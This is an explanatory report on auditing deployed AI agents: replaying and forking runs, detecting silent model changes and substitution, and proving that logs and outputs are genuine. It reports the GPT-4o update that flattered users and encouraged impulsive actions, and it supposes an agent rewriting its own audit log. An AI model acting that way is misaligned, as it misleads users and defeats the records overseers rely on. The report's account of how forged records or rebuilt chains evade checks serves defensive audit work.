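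The effect of a change can be hard to predict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that moved the same wrong claims between the model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. Moving the claims changed the rate at which models explicitly corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis ran the test most relevant to the shop. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, answered customers and corrected stock records. For each of 62 failed runs, another model chose one action to replace. The software restored the state before that action, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, it also ran five continuations after repeating the original action.

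In the control, the researchers restarted the runs from random steps without changing anything, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, an auditor could easily credit a change for a success that would have happened anyway. Compared with the control, the best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

If changing one step makes a failed run succeed, that step is not necessarily the only cause of the failure. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. With the email replaced, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five when nothing was changed. Making the agent check a particular order nine steps earlier also helped, with three successes compared with none without that change.

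Other methods look for causes in similar ways. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step and reruns the later ones, though in some cases it predicts the outcome instead. It found a small repair for 42.7% of failed runs. *Causal Agent Replay* resamples a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

Predictions from old logs can be badly wrong. Gonuguntla made about 700 forks of coding runs and continued each with either the same model or a different one. When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the original in about 75% of forks, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. The study then used each model's separate logs to predict whether the switched runs would succeed. The predictions missed all three successes and included two that never happened. The logs didn't contain the situations the new model faced. However, these are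 only five cases, and the small models rarely solved anything.

Faramesh's argument is convincing for questions about what the agent did and whether it had permission. It does not extend to why the agent did it, because a stored response stays the same whatever the auditor deletes from the prompt. Rerunning the model can test causes, but the result describes how that model tends to behave in the restored situation. If the provider has changed the model since September, the result may not describe the model that refused the refund.

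Removing a document may change more than one part of the prompt, because the harness may use the freed space to keep an older message that it originally dropped. The auditor can avoid this by editing the finished prompt instead of rebuilding it, and can replace the document with neutral text of the same length. The change must also reach the model. In the experimental intervention mode of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, a substituted tool response changes the saved output but doesn't affect the new run.

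Some edits to an agent's history create situations that could never have occurred. If the agent has already paid a mistaken refund, deleting that step from its history leaves the payment in the database. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring the mistake's full effect by forking before it, or by changing the history and the database together.

### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the agent once told a customer about a 15% restocking fee that the shop doesn't charge. One of the help pages in its prompt described a former supplier's fee, and the auditor wants to know whether that page was responsible. First, the behaviour has to appear again. If it occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

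1 - (1 - p)^n

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)

At a rate of 2%, this gives 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 runs. Twenty runs would have a 33% chance of producing the fee. The auditor would need 29 runs for a behaviour with a 10% rate and 2,995 for one with a 0.1% rate. If 149 runs produce no fee, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, but not that it is zero.

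Showing that the page made a difference takes more runs. At a 2% rate, 149 runs with the page would produce about three fees on average. Suppose the auditor sees three, and none in 149 runs without the page. If the page had no effect, each fee would be equally likely to occur in either group, so all three would occur in the runs with the page one time in eight. If there were five fees, all five would occur in those runs one time in 32. To expect five fees, the auditor would need about 250 runs with the page and another 250 without it.

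Five hundred runs would take 33,000 steps at 66 steps per run, the average for the failed runs in Canale and Soulis's experiment. The auditor could avoid most of those steps by forking the conversation just before the answer, but this would measure the rate only given everything that had already happened in this conversation. To estimate how many other customers heard about the fee, the auditor would have to run other conversations from the start.

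The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, all 149 runs would give the same answer, so the auditor has to change the seed for each run.

Even a very large experiment might not show whether the page made the difference in a particular case. If the agent mentioned the fee in 4% of runs with the page and 2% without it, the page would account for about half of the mentions in runs that included it, assuming it never prevented one. The auditor still couldn't tell whether this customer would have heard about the fee without the page.

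## Observed changes in deployed models

To judge whether the refund agent's hosted model has changed since September, the shop's auditor has only the model's name, its answers and whatever the provider discloses.

### What a model's name identifies

The name in a log can be anything from a brand to an exact version:

| Identifier | Example | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Product name** | "ChatGPT" | Very little, since many models have run under it |
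| **Family name** | "GPT-4" | The family, but not the snapshot |
| **Moving alias** | "chat-latest" | Whichever snapshot was live at the time, if the provider publishes a dated history |
| **Snapshot identifier** | "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" | One fixed set of weights, on the provider's word |
| **Serving fingerprint** | A code returned with each answer | That the server's configuration has changed, but not which weights it runs |

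A *router*, which chooses a model or server for each request, complicates all of these. The kettle case took two model calls, and a router could have sent them to different models. The auditor would then need a record of the router's choice for each call.

Moving aliases can hide large changes in a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

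A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Identifiers for the Claude 4.6 generation contain no date, but Anthropic documents them as fixed snapshots, according to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). Even a snapshot identifier ties a past call to particular weights only if the provider truthfully reports which model it served. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes the model names in hosted services as claims rather than cryptographic attestations.

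Many users don't record the snapshot. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) collected 56,359 mentions of closed models from papers on language processing and found that only 14% gave an exact snapshot.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. OpenAI openly offered these snapshots as different versions, so the study measured the effect of an ordinary update and did not look for secret changes to a fixed snapshot.

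Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 98% to 22%. Random sampling would cause some differences even without an update, so the researchers also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the survey. The two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. By comparison, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed between March and June.

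The researchers also gave the models 50 programming problems. In March, 52% of GPT-4's answers ran and passed the tests exactly as written, compared with 10% in June. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, objected that the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct. For a revised version, the researchers removed the extra text before testing, and GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

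The response also criticised the prime-number test, which originally contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but not its ability. In their revised paper, Chen and colleagues used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a sharp drop. The results may differ because the critics excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues included even numbers and multiples of five, which are much easier to recognise as composite.

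A change in behaviour can matter for an audit even if the model's ability stays the same or improves. If the refund agent's model started putting formatting marks around its tool calls, the harness might reject them, and customers would not get their refunds.

### A test for whether two samples differ

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question of which model a service is running as a standard statistical problem. The shop could apply their method as follows:

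1. In September, send a fixed set of prompts to the model several times each and save the answers. Gao and colleagues typically used 25 prompts, with about ten answers per prompt, at a temperature of 1. For an open-weight model, the answers can come from a trusted local copy instead.
2. In December, send the same prompts with the same settings and save a second sample.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. Then calculate a distance between the samples:

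   D = (average similarity within September) + (average similarity within December) - 2 × (average similarity between September and December)

If nothing has changed, answers from different months should be about as similar as answers from the same month, so D should be close to zero.
4. Pool the answers, divide them at random into two new groups and calculate D again. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. This *permutation test* shows how large D can be by chance.
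5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of random divisions in which D is at least as large as the original value. If it is below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 5%, reject the hypothesis that both samples came from the same distribution.

Suppose each sample contains four one-word answers to a single prompt, and all the September answers are "declined" and all the December answers are "approved". Then D = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the words completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 3%, and the test rejects. If one of the December answers were "declined", ten of the 70 divisions would give a D as large as the observed one. The p-value would be about 14%, and the test would not reject.

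Gao and colleagues usually drew extra samples from the reference model instead of shuffling, but found the same trends with both methods. They tested models that had been *quantized* (stored at lower precision to save money) or watermarked so that the operator could recognise their text. The test had a median 77% chance of detecting these changes. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but the chance was about 75% for closely related Llama models.

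In summer 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses through which companies serve models, from nine companies offering Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every endpoint from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

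A rejection shows that two services, or one service at two times, probably respond differently to the chosen prompts, but not that anyone changed the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also alter their output with undocumented sampling settings and default system prompts. Some rejections happen by chance. At a 1% threshold, an hourly test of an unchanged service would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

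A pass is also limited evidence that the model hasn't changed. A test with a 77% chance of detecting a certain change misses it about one time in four, and other prompts might have revealed a difference. The samples describe the service only at the times they were collected, so even a perfect match between early September and December wouldn't rule out a brief fault on the day of the kettle refusal.

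### Tracking services over time

Running a full test every hour is expensive, so later researchers looked for cheaper ways to detect changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities vary slightly between calls, so the method compares their averages using a permutation test.

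To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method gave the altered one the higher score about 92% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test. The method also cost about a thousandth as much as that test.

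The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a one in five chance of changing at least once in three months. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though their published weights are fixed.

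Nobody confirmed these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new infrastructure. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably meant the provider had altered the tokenizer.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that needs only the model's text output. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned token probabilities. The test relies on the same near ties between tokens that make exact repetition difficult. The researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different first tokens. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so the model returns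 the same first token every time.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. A customer who logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model.

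There is less evidence that models change at their original provider while the snapshot name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluating model, using gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator. The measured link between evaluator and agent averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. Eight runs are enough to show such a large difference, but a change in the serving software could also have caused it.

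*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a Claude model's behavior changed while its identifier stayed the same. Two questions about veterinary cases began to produce refusals. One part of the bias the researchers were measuring halved, while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing identifier, and the researchers suspect that the serving layer caused the changes. They recommend recording the date of every call and repeating a few fixed test questions.

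Those repeats should cover more than one day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' scores for presidential actions differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The study took place just before the US midterm elections, which may have increased the drift. A long series can also help date a change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models' predictions of a material property for 18 months and traced a sudden shift to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024.

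### Substituted models

Some customers buy access through a reseller, which can pass their requests to a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to provide models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official service and about 37% through the three unofficial services that the team examined closely.

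The team also used *model fingerprinting*, which tries to identify a model from its answers to specially designed questions. A serving fingerprint, by contrast, is supplied by the provider. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the identity check and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence that a model was substituted, but not proof. They regard low scores as weaker evidence, because an unstable service can also give worse answers.

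Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test requests will reach that model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites an earlier study that found output-based checks to be unreliable against partial substitution and quantization. *API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that remain unusual after allowing for the settings that honest providers use.

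A provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to avoid recognisable query patterns. The test requires a local copy of the genuine model, so an outside auditor can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

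Providers know much more about their own changes than outsiders do, and they sometimes publish detailed accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again. A record of the model name and date would not identify the version a user had during either changeover.

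The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's tests had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It acknowledged its release notes had lacked detail and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024.

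Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers a period in August and September 2025 when Claude gave worse answers. The company blamed infrastructure faults alone, so the names of the affected models stayed the same:

| Fault | Models affected | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing error** | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Began 5 August; Anthropic started releasing the fix on 4 September |
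| **Server misconfiguration** | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | English answers sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code had obvious errors | 25 August to 2 September |
| **Compiler bug** | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Began in late August; Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September |

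The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. An affected user's later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

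An auditor trying to explain a strange answer from that hour would need to know which server produced it. The name "Sonnet 4" doesn't identify the server, and replaying the request after the repair would probably produce a normal answer. Gao and colleagues' test would probably also miss a fault that affected 0.8% of requests, since only about two of 250 answers would come from the wrong servers.

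Anthropic had difficulty reproducing the compiler bug even with full access. The bug depended on the batch size, on which operations had run before, and on whether debugging tools were on. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its standard evaluations had missed the decline in quality, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. Customers can compare their own logs with the dated entries in Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), but the entries do not identify individual requests.

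### When old models disappear

An auditor who has an exact snapshot identifier may still be unable to call the model because the provider has retired it. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) checked the models used in biomedical papers against the retirement dates that providers had published by July 2026. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for 16 months, from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the papers that used it appeared after its retirement. GPT-5 was due to retire on 11 December 2026, also 16 months after its release in August 2025. In 42% of the model uses that the study counted, the model had retired before publication or was due to retire within two years.

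Dong and colleagues examined 20,575 language-processing papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 34% relied on at least one model that had been shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, all the closed models they used had been shut down.

An open-weight model can outlast the companies that host it, but a hosted version may still disappear quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight model variants through one provider, which withdrew four of them a month later. One of the four was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run it elsewhere, but they wouldn't necessarily reproduce the provider's precision or other settings.

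Replaying a closed model depends on its developer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment protects against permanent loss, but it doesn't entitle an auditor to run a retired model. Keeping every model available is expensive, and the cost rises with the number in service.

The same stored weights can also behave differently after the serving software changes. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic replaced its approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one and ran some calculations at higher precision. It warned that the new method might slightly change which unlikely tokens the model could choose. Loading the August weights into the repaired software would not reproduce the compiler bug, and would not always reproduce the model's earlier normal behaviour.

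The same problem affects old models that are still available. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) notes that researchers who compare generations of models can test the older ones only as providers serve them now. To restore a retired model faithfully, a developer would need the old software and compatible chips as well as the weights. An auditor could then compare the restored model's answers with those saved while the original was in service, if enough of them were saved.

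## Checking that a record is genuine

Every replay starts from a stored record, and the organisation that stores it often has an interest in the outcome. The kettle shop could change the order's age in its log to justify the refusal. The model's provider could run a cheaper model than the one it names in its response. The agent could also alter the log if the shop keeps it on a machine where the agent can run commands. Some cryptographic methods reveal later changes to a record, and others test whether the named model produced the recorded output.

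### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the lookup tool had returned the kettle's delivery date, 28 days ago, so the agent was wrong to refuse the refund. The log might then hold three entries. The table uses short, made-up fingerprints, but real ones are often 64 characters long.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
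|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Customer asks for a refund | 0000 | 3f9a |
| **2** | Lookup returns an age of 28 days | 3f9a | b27c |
| **3** | Agent refuses the refund | b27c | 51de |

The software computes each entry's fingerprint from its content and the previous fingerprint. If a manager later changes "28" to "34", entry 2 no longer produces b27c, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. The manager could replace b27c with the new value, but entry 3 would still contain the old one. If the manager updates entry 3 as well, the chain is consistent again, and the only sign of the change is that the last fingerprint, the *head*, is no longer 51de. The auditor can notice this only by comparing it with a copy of the old head that the manager couldn't alter.

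Deleting the end of a log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes safeguards for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the manager deletes entry 3, the remaining log looks like the complete log of a two-entry episode. The auditor can detect this by comparing the log with a head and an entry count that someone else holds.

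*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that keeps such a chain. It records source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. Each event links to the earlier ones it relied on, so a reviewer can start from the refusal and trace it back to the order lookup and the help pages. Recording an event takes about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an ordinary list, but this is still negligible next to the time a model call takes. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

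In 2,000 trials, Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event in a log, and the library detected every change. The test was easy because Nakrani never recomputed the rest of the chain after a change. Deleting the final event would normally leave a valid chain, so the library's detection of every deletion suggests that only earlier events were deleted. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could rebuild the whole chain, and leaves storing copies of the chain's head elsewhere for future work.

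A chain can also remain verifiable after private data is deleted. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which actions an agent may take, the fingerprints cover a digest of each entry's contents instead of the stored contents, so the operator can erase a customer's messages after a fixed period and still verify the chain.

### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A *digital signature* ties an entry to a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key. Signed entries are the top level of Nian and colleagues' integrity scale. They reveal changes by outsiders, or by an agent that can't reach the key, but not by the key's owner. If the shop signs its own log, it can rewrite the kettle entries and sign them again. But if the employee who approves large refunds signs each approval with their own key, the shop can't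 invent an approval without that key.

For an *outside timestamp*, the shop sends the head of its chain to an independent service, which signs it together with the time. A log rewritten in November would have no valid timestamp from September. However, the service doesn't receive the entries, so it can't check whether they are true. The shop could also timestamp several versions on the same day and later present whichever suited it.

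A *public transparency log*, a list that anyone can inspect and that its operator can only add to, makes that harder. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single root fingerprint remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator need only supply about 20 other fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. If the shop had to publish one head a day under its own name, anyone could see if it published two for 2 September. Outsiders should also compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

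Deployers need not publish anything if they can find an independent witness. A witness that the operator runs would give its customers no proof that the record is genuine. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for agents, recommends that a party outside the operator's control periodically store the number of records and the latest fingerprint.

None of these measures can detect an event that was never logged, because they apply only to the entries in the log. The shop could leave out the kettle refusal, then chain, sign, timestamp and publish the rest, and every check would pass. The checks would also pass if an entry was false when it was recorded, for example because the provider reported the wrong model name.

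### Re-running the model with a tolerance

To find out whether a particular model wrote the refusal letter, a verifier can run the model again and allow for small rounding differences. The main method in *DiFR* needs the text, the weights and the sampling seed:

1. The provider generates the answer with a known seed and keeps the prompt, settings and seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer to its own copy of the model in one pass. This gives the scores for every position at once.
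3. At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the provider's software added to the scores, and finds the token it would have chosen itself.
4. It calculates how far the answer's token fell short of that choice:

   gap = max over i of [z(i) + T × g(i)] - [z(a) + T × g(a)]

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, g(i) is the noise, and a is the token in the answer.
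5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with those from honest runs on trusted machines.

Suppose the temperature is 1, "declined" has a score of 2 and noise of 0.5, and "approved" has a score of 1 and noise of 1.4. The totals are 2.5 and 2.4, so the verifier would choose "declined". If the letter contains "approved", the gap is only 0.1, and rounding might explain it. If the noise for "approved" were 0.2, the gap would be 1.3, which is much more suspicious.

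In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Some smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, so a 200-token refusal letter would be too short to reveal them. In the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion parameters), the basic method could not reliably detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

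TOPLOC, an earlier method, compares the model's internal activations instead of its choice of tokens. The provider stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer, and the verifier checks whether its own are close enough. *DiFR* also has a version that uses activations. This version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods such as TOPLOC.

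Stored activations can show that the model processed the refusal letter, but not that it wrote it. An employee could write the letter themselves, run it through the model and store the resulting activations, which would match perfectly.

Everyone else has to trust the verifier and its copy of the weights, although the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider. For a closed model, only the provider or someone else with access to the weights can do the check. *DiFR* estimates that models process a finished answer three to five times as fast as they generate one, and *VeriLLM* (2025) estimates that a check takes about 1% of the computation of the original run. A verifier can also reduce the total computation by checking only a random sample.

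*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes checking a multi-step process by rerunning each step several times with its recorded inputs. The verifier accepts the stored output if its median distance from the new outputs is below a threshold. The paper describes a match as evidence of consistency, not provenance, because a forged refusal that resembles the agent's usual ones would pass.

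### Exact checks without special kernels

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers often need no tolerance for numerical differences. Ordinary serving software gave bit-identical results when the weights and the whole numerical configuration stayed the same, including how the model was divided among GPUs and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes while the server runs, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

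Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test of one attention block from Qwen3-4B, and Cankaya validated a complete pass through the model. With such a program, the auditor could check the letter even after the shop had replaced its A100s with H100s. The program has not yet handled a mixture-of-experts model. *Hawkeye* (2026) separately reproduced 100,000 small GPU matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, but didn't build them into a complete model.

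Emulation is slow, but a verifier can check a small sample. If 0.1% of a provider's records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with emulation. Random checks work against a provider that cheats regularly, but if the shop forged only the kettle letter, the auditor would have to check that letter to find the forgery.

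When two parties get different results, they can find the source of the difference without a judge having to repeat the whole calculation. In *TAO* (2025), the parties compare intermediate results and repeatedly narrow the dispute until one operation remains. The judge then checks whether the result of that operation is within its allowed rounding error. If each round halved the disputed part of a 10,000-operation calculation, they would need 14 rounds.

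### Attestation by trusted hardware

With attestation, the verifier doesn't need the weights or a second run. A processor with a protected mode signs a statement about the software it is running, in roughly these steps:

1. As the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a *measurement*.
2. The customer sends a new random number, so the server can't reuse an old statement.
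3. The hardware signs the number and the measurement with a key tied to the chip.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement against the software they expected.
5. To create evidence for a later audit, the protected software also signs each answer together with fingerprints of the weights and the compiled instruction set.

The customer has to trust at least one chip manufacturer, and often more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's protected GPUs also need a protected host processor. It adds that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but that the newer B100 encrypts both. An attacker who stole a signing key could produce false statements that passed every check.

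A measurement also identifies software without showing that it works properly. Attestation would not have caught the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, because Anthropic was running the software it meant to run.

Confidential computing reduces performance only slightly if the operator configures the system well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a 1% to 3% loss of throughput on B200 GPUs, but a 30% to 40% loss with standard serving software. They work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful. The protected mode did not reduce usable memory, so it shouldn't limit the size of model a server can hold. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested models up to Qwen3-30B-A3B on a single GPU.

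### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a user's phone or computer. Apple lists each software release in a public transparency log. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' signed measurements and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

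Apple committed to publishing the software image for each release within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it released a research environment that runs on a Mac. Outsiders can use it to check the log, start a published release in a virtual machine, run demonstration models on it, and modify the software to look for flaws. Apple published the source code of some security components and offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

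Outsiders still have to trust Apple on several points. It designs the chips and issues the certificates that identify genuine servers, although an independent observer monitors its hardware checks. A virtual machine on a researcher's computer can't reveal tampering with a server in a data centre. A release may handle requests for weeks before anyone outside can inspect it. The demonstration models are little help in predicting how the production models will behave.

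The service would also be a poor source of evidence for the kettle audit, because Apple designed it to protect privacy by deleting each request after answering it. Attestation could show what software the servers were allowed to run, but the auditor would have to rely on whatever record of the refusal the user's device had kept.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model produced an output without giving the verifier the weights or requiring trust in a chip. The usual steps are:

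1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which the proof system can handle exactly.
3. It runs the model and keeps the intermediate values.
4. It generates a proof that the committed weights and the stated input lead to the stated output.
5. The verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running the model.

A verifier can use random numbers to check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two square matrices W and X gives Y. The verifier can choose a random row of numbers r and compare r × Y with (r × W) × X. For matrices with 2,048 rows, this takes about 13 million multiplications instead of 8.6 billion, and a wrong Y is very unlikely to pass. This check, named after Freivalds, requires the verifier to have the matrices. Proof systems combine similar random checks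 with commitments so that the verifier doesn't need the weights.

The verifier still has to trust the cryptography and the translation of the model into equations. Some systems also rely on secret setup values, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, add that a commitment identifies a model's weights but not its marketing name. Someone has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model the provider advertises.

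Producing the proofs is expensive. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, present a system that proves complete answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, and Lim and Yong proved parts of a run of a much larger model:

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
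| **DeepProve** | GPT-2 | A complete answer | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| **zkLLM** | Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| **Lim and Yong** | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the run's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds | 46 seconds |

At DeepProve's rate for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, proving a 200-token letter would take just over a minute. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on 32 processor threads and needed 104 seconds for 16 tokens. The shorter length may explain part of the difference, since proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. Across published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. The two systems for which ordinary running times were also available were 10 to 1,000 times slower with proofs.

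The largest model in these comparisons is Llama 4 Maverick, with about 401 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) reports that a system called FlashProve produced proofs for it in batches of 24 prompts, with each proof covering one token.

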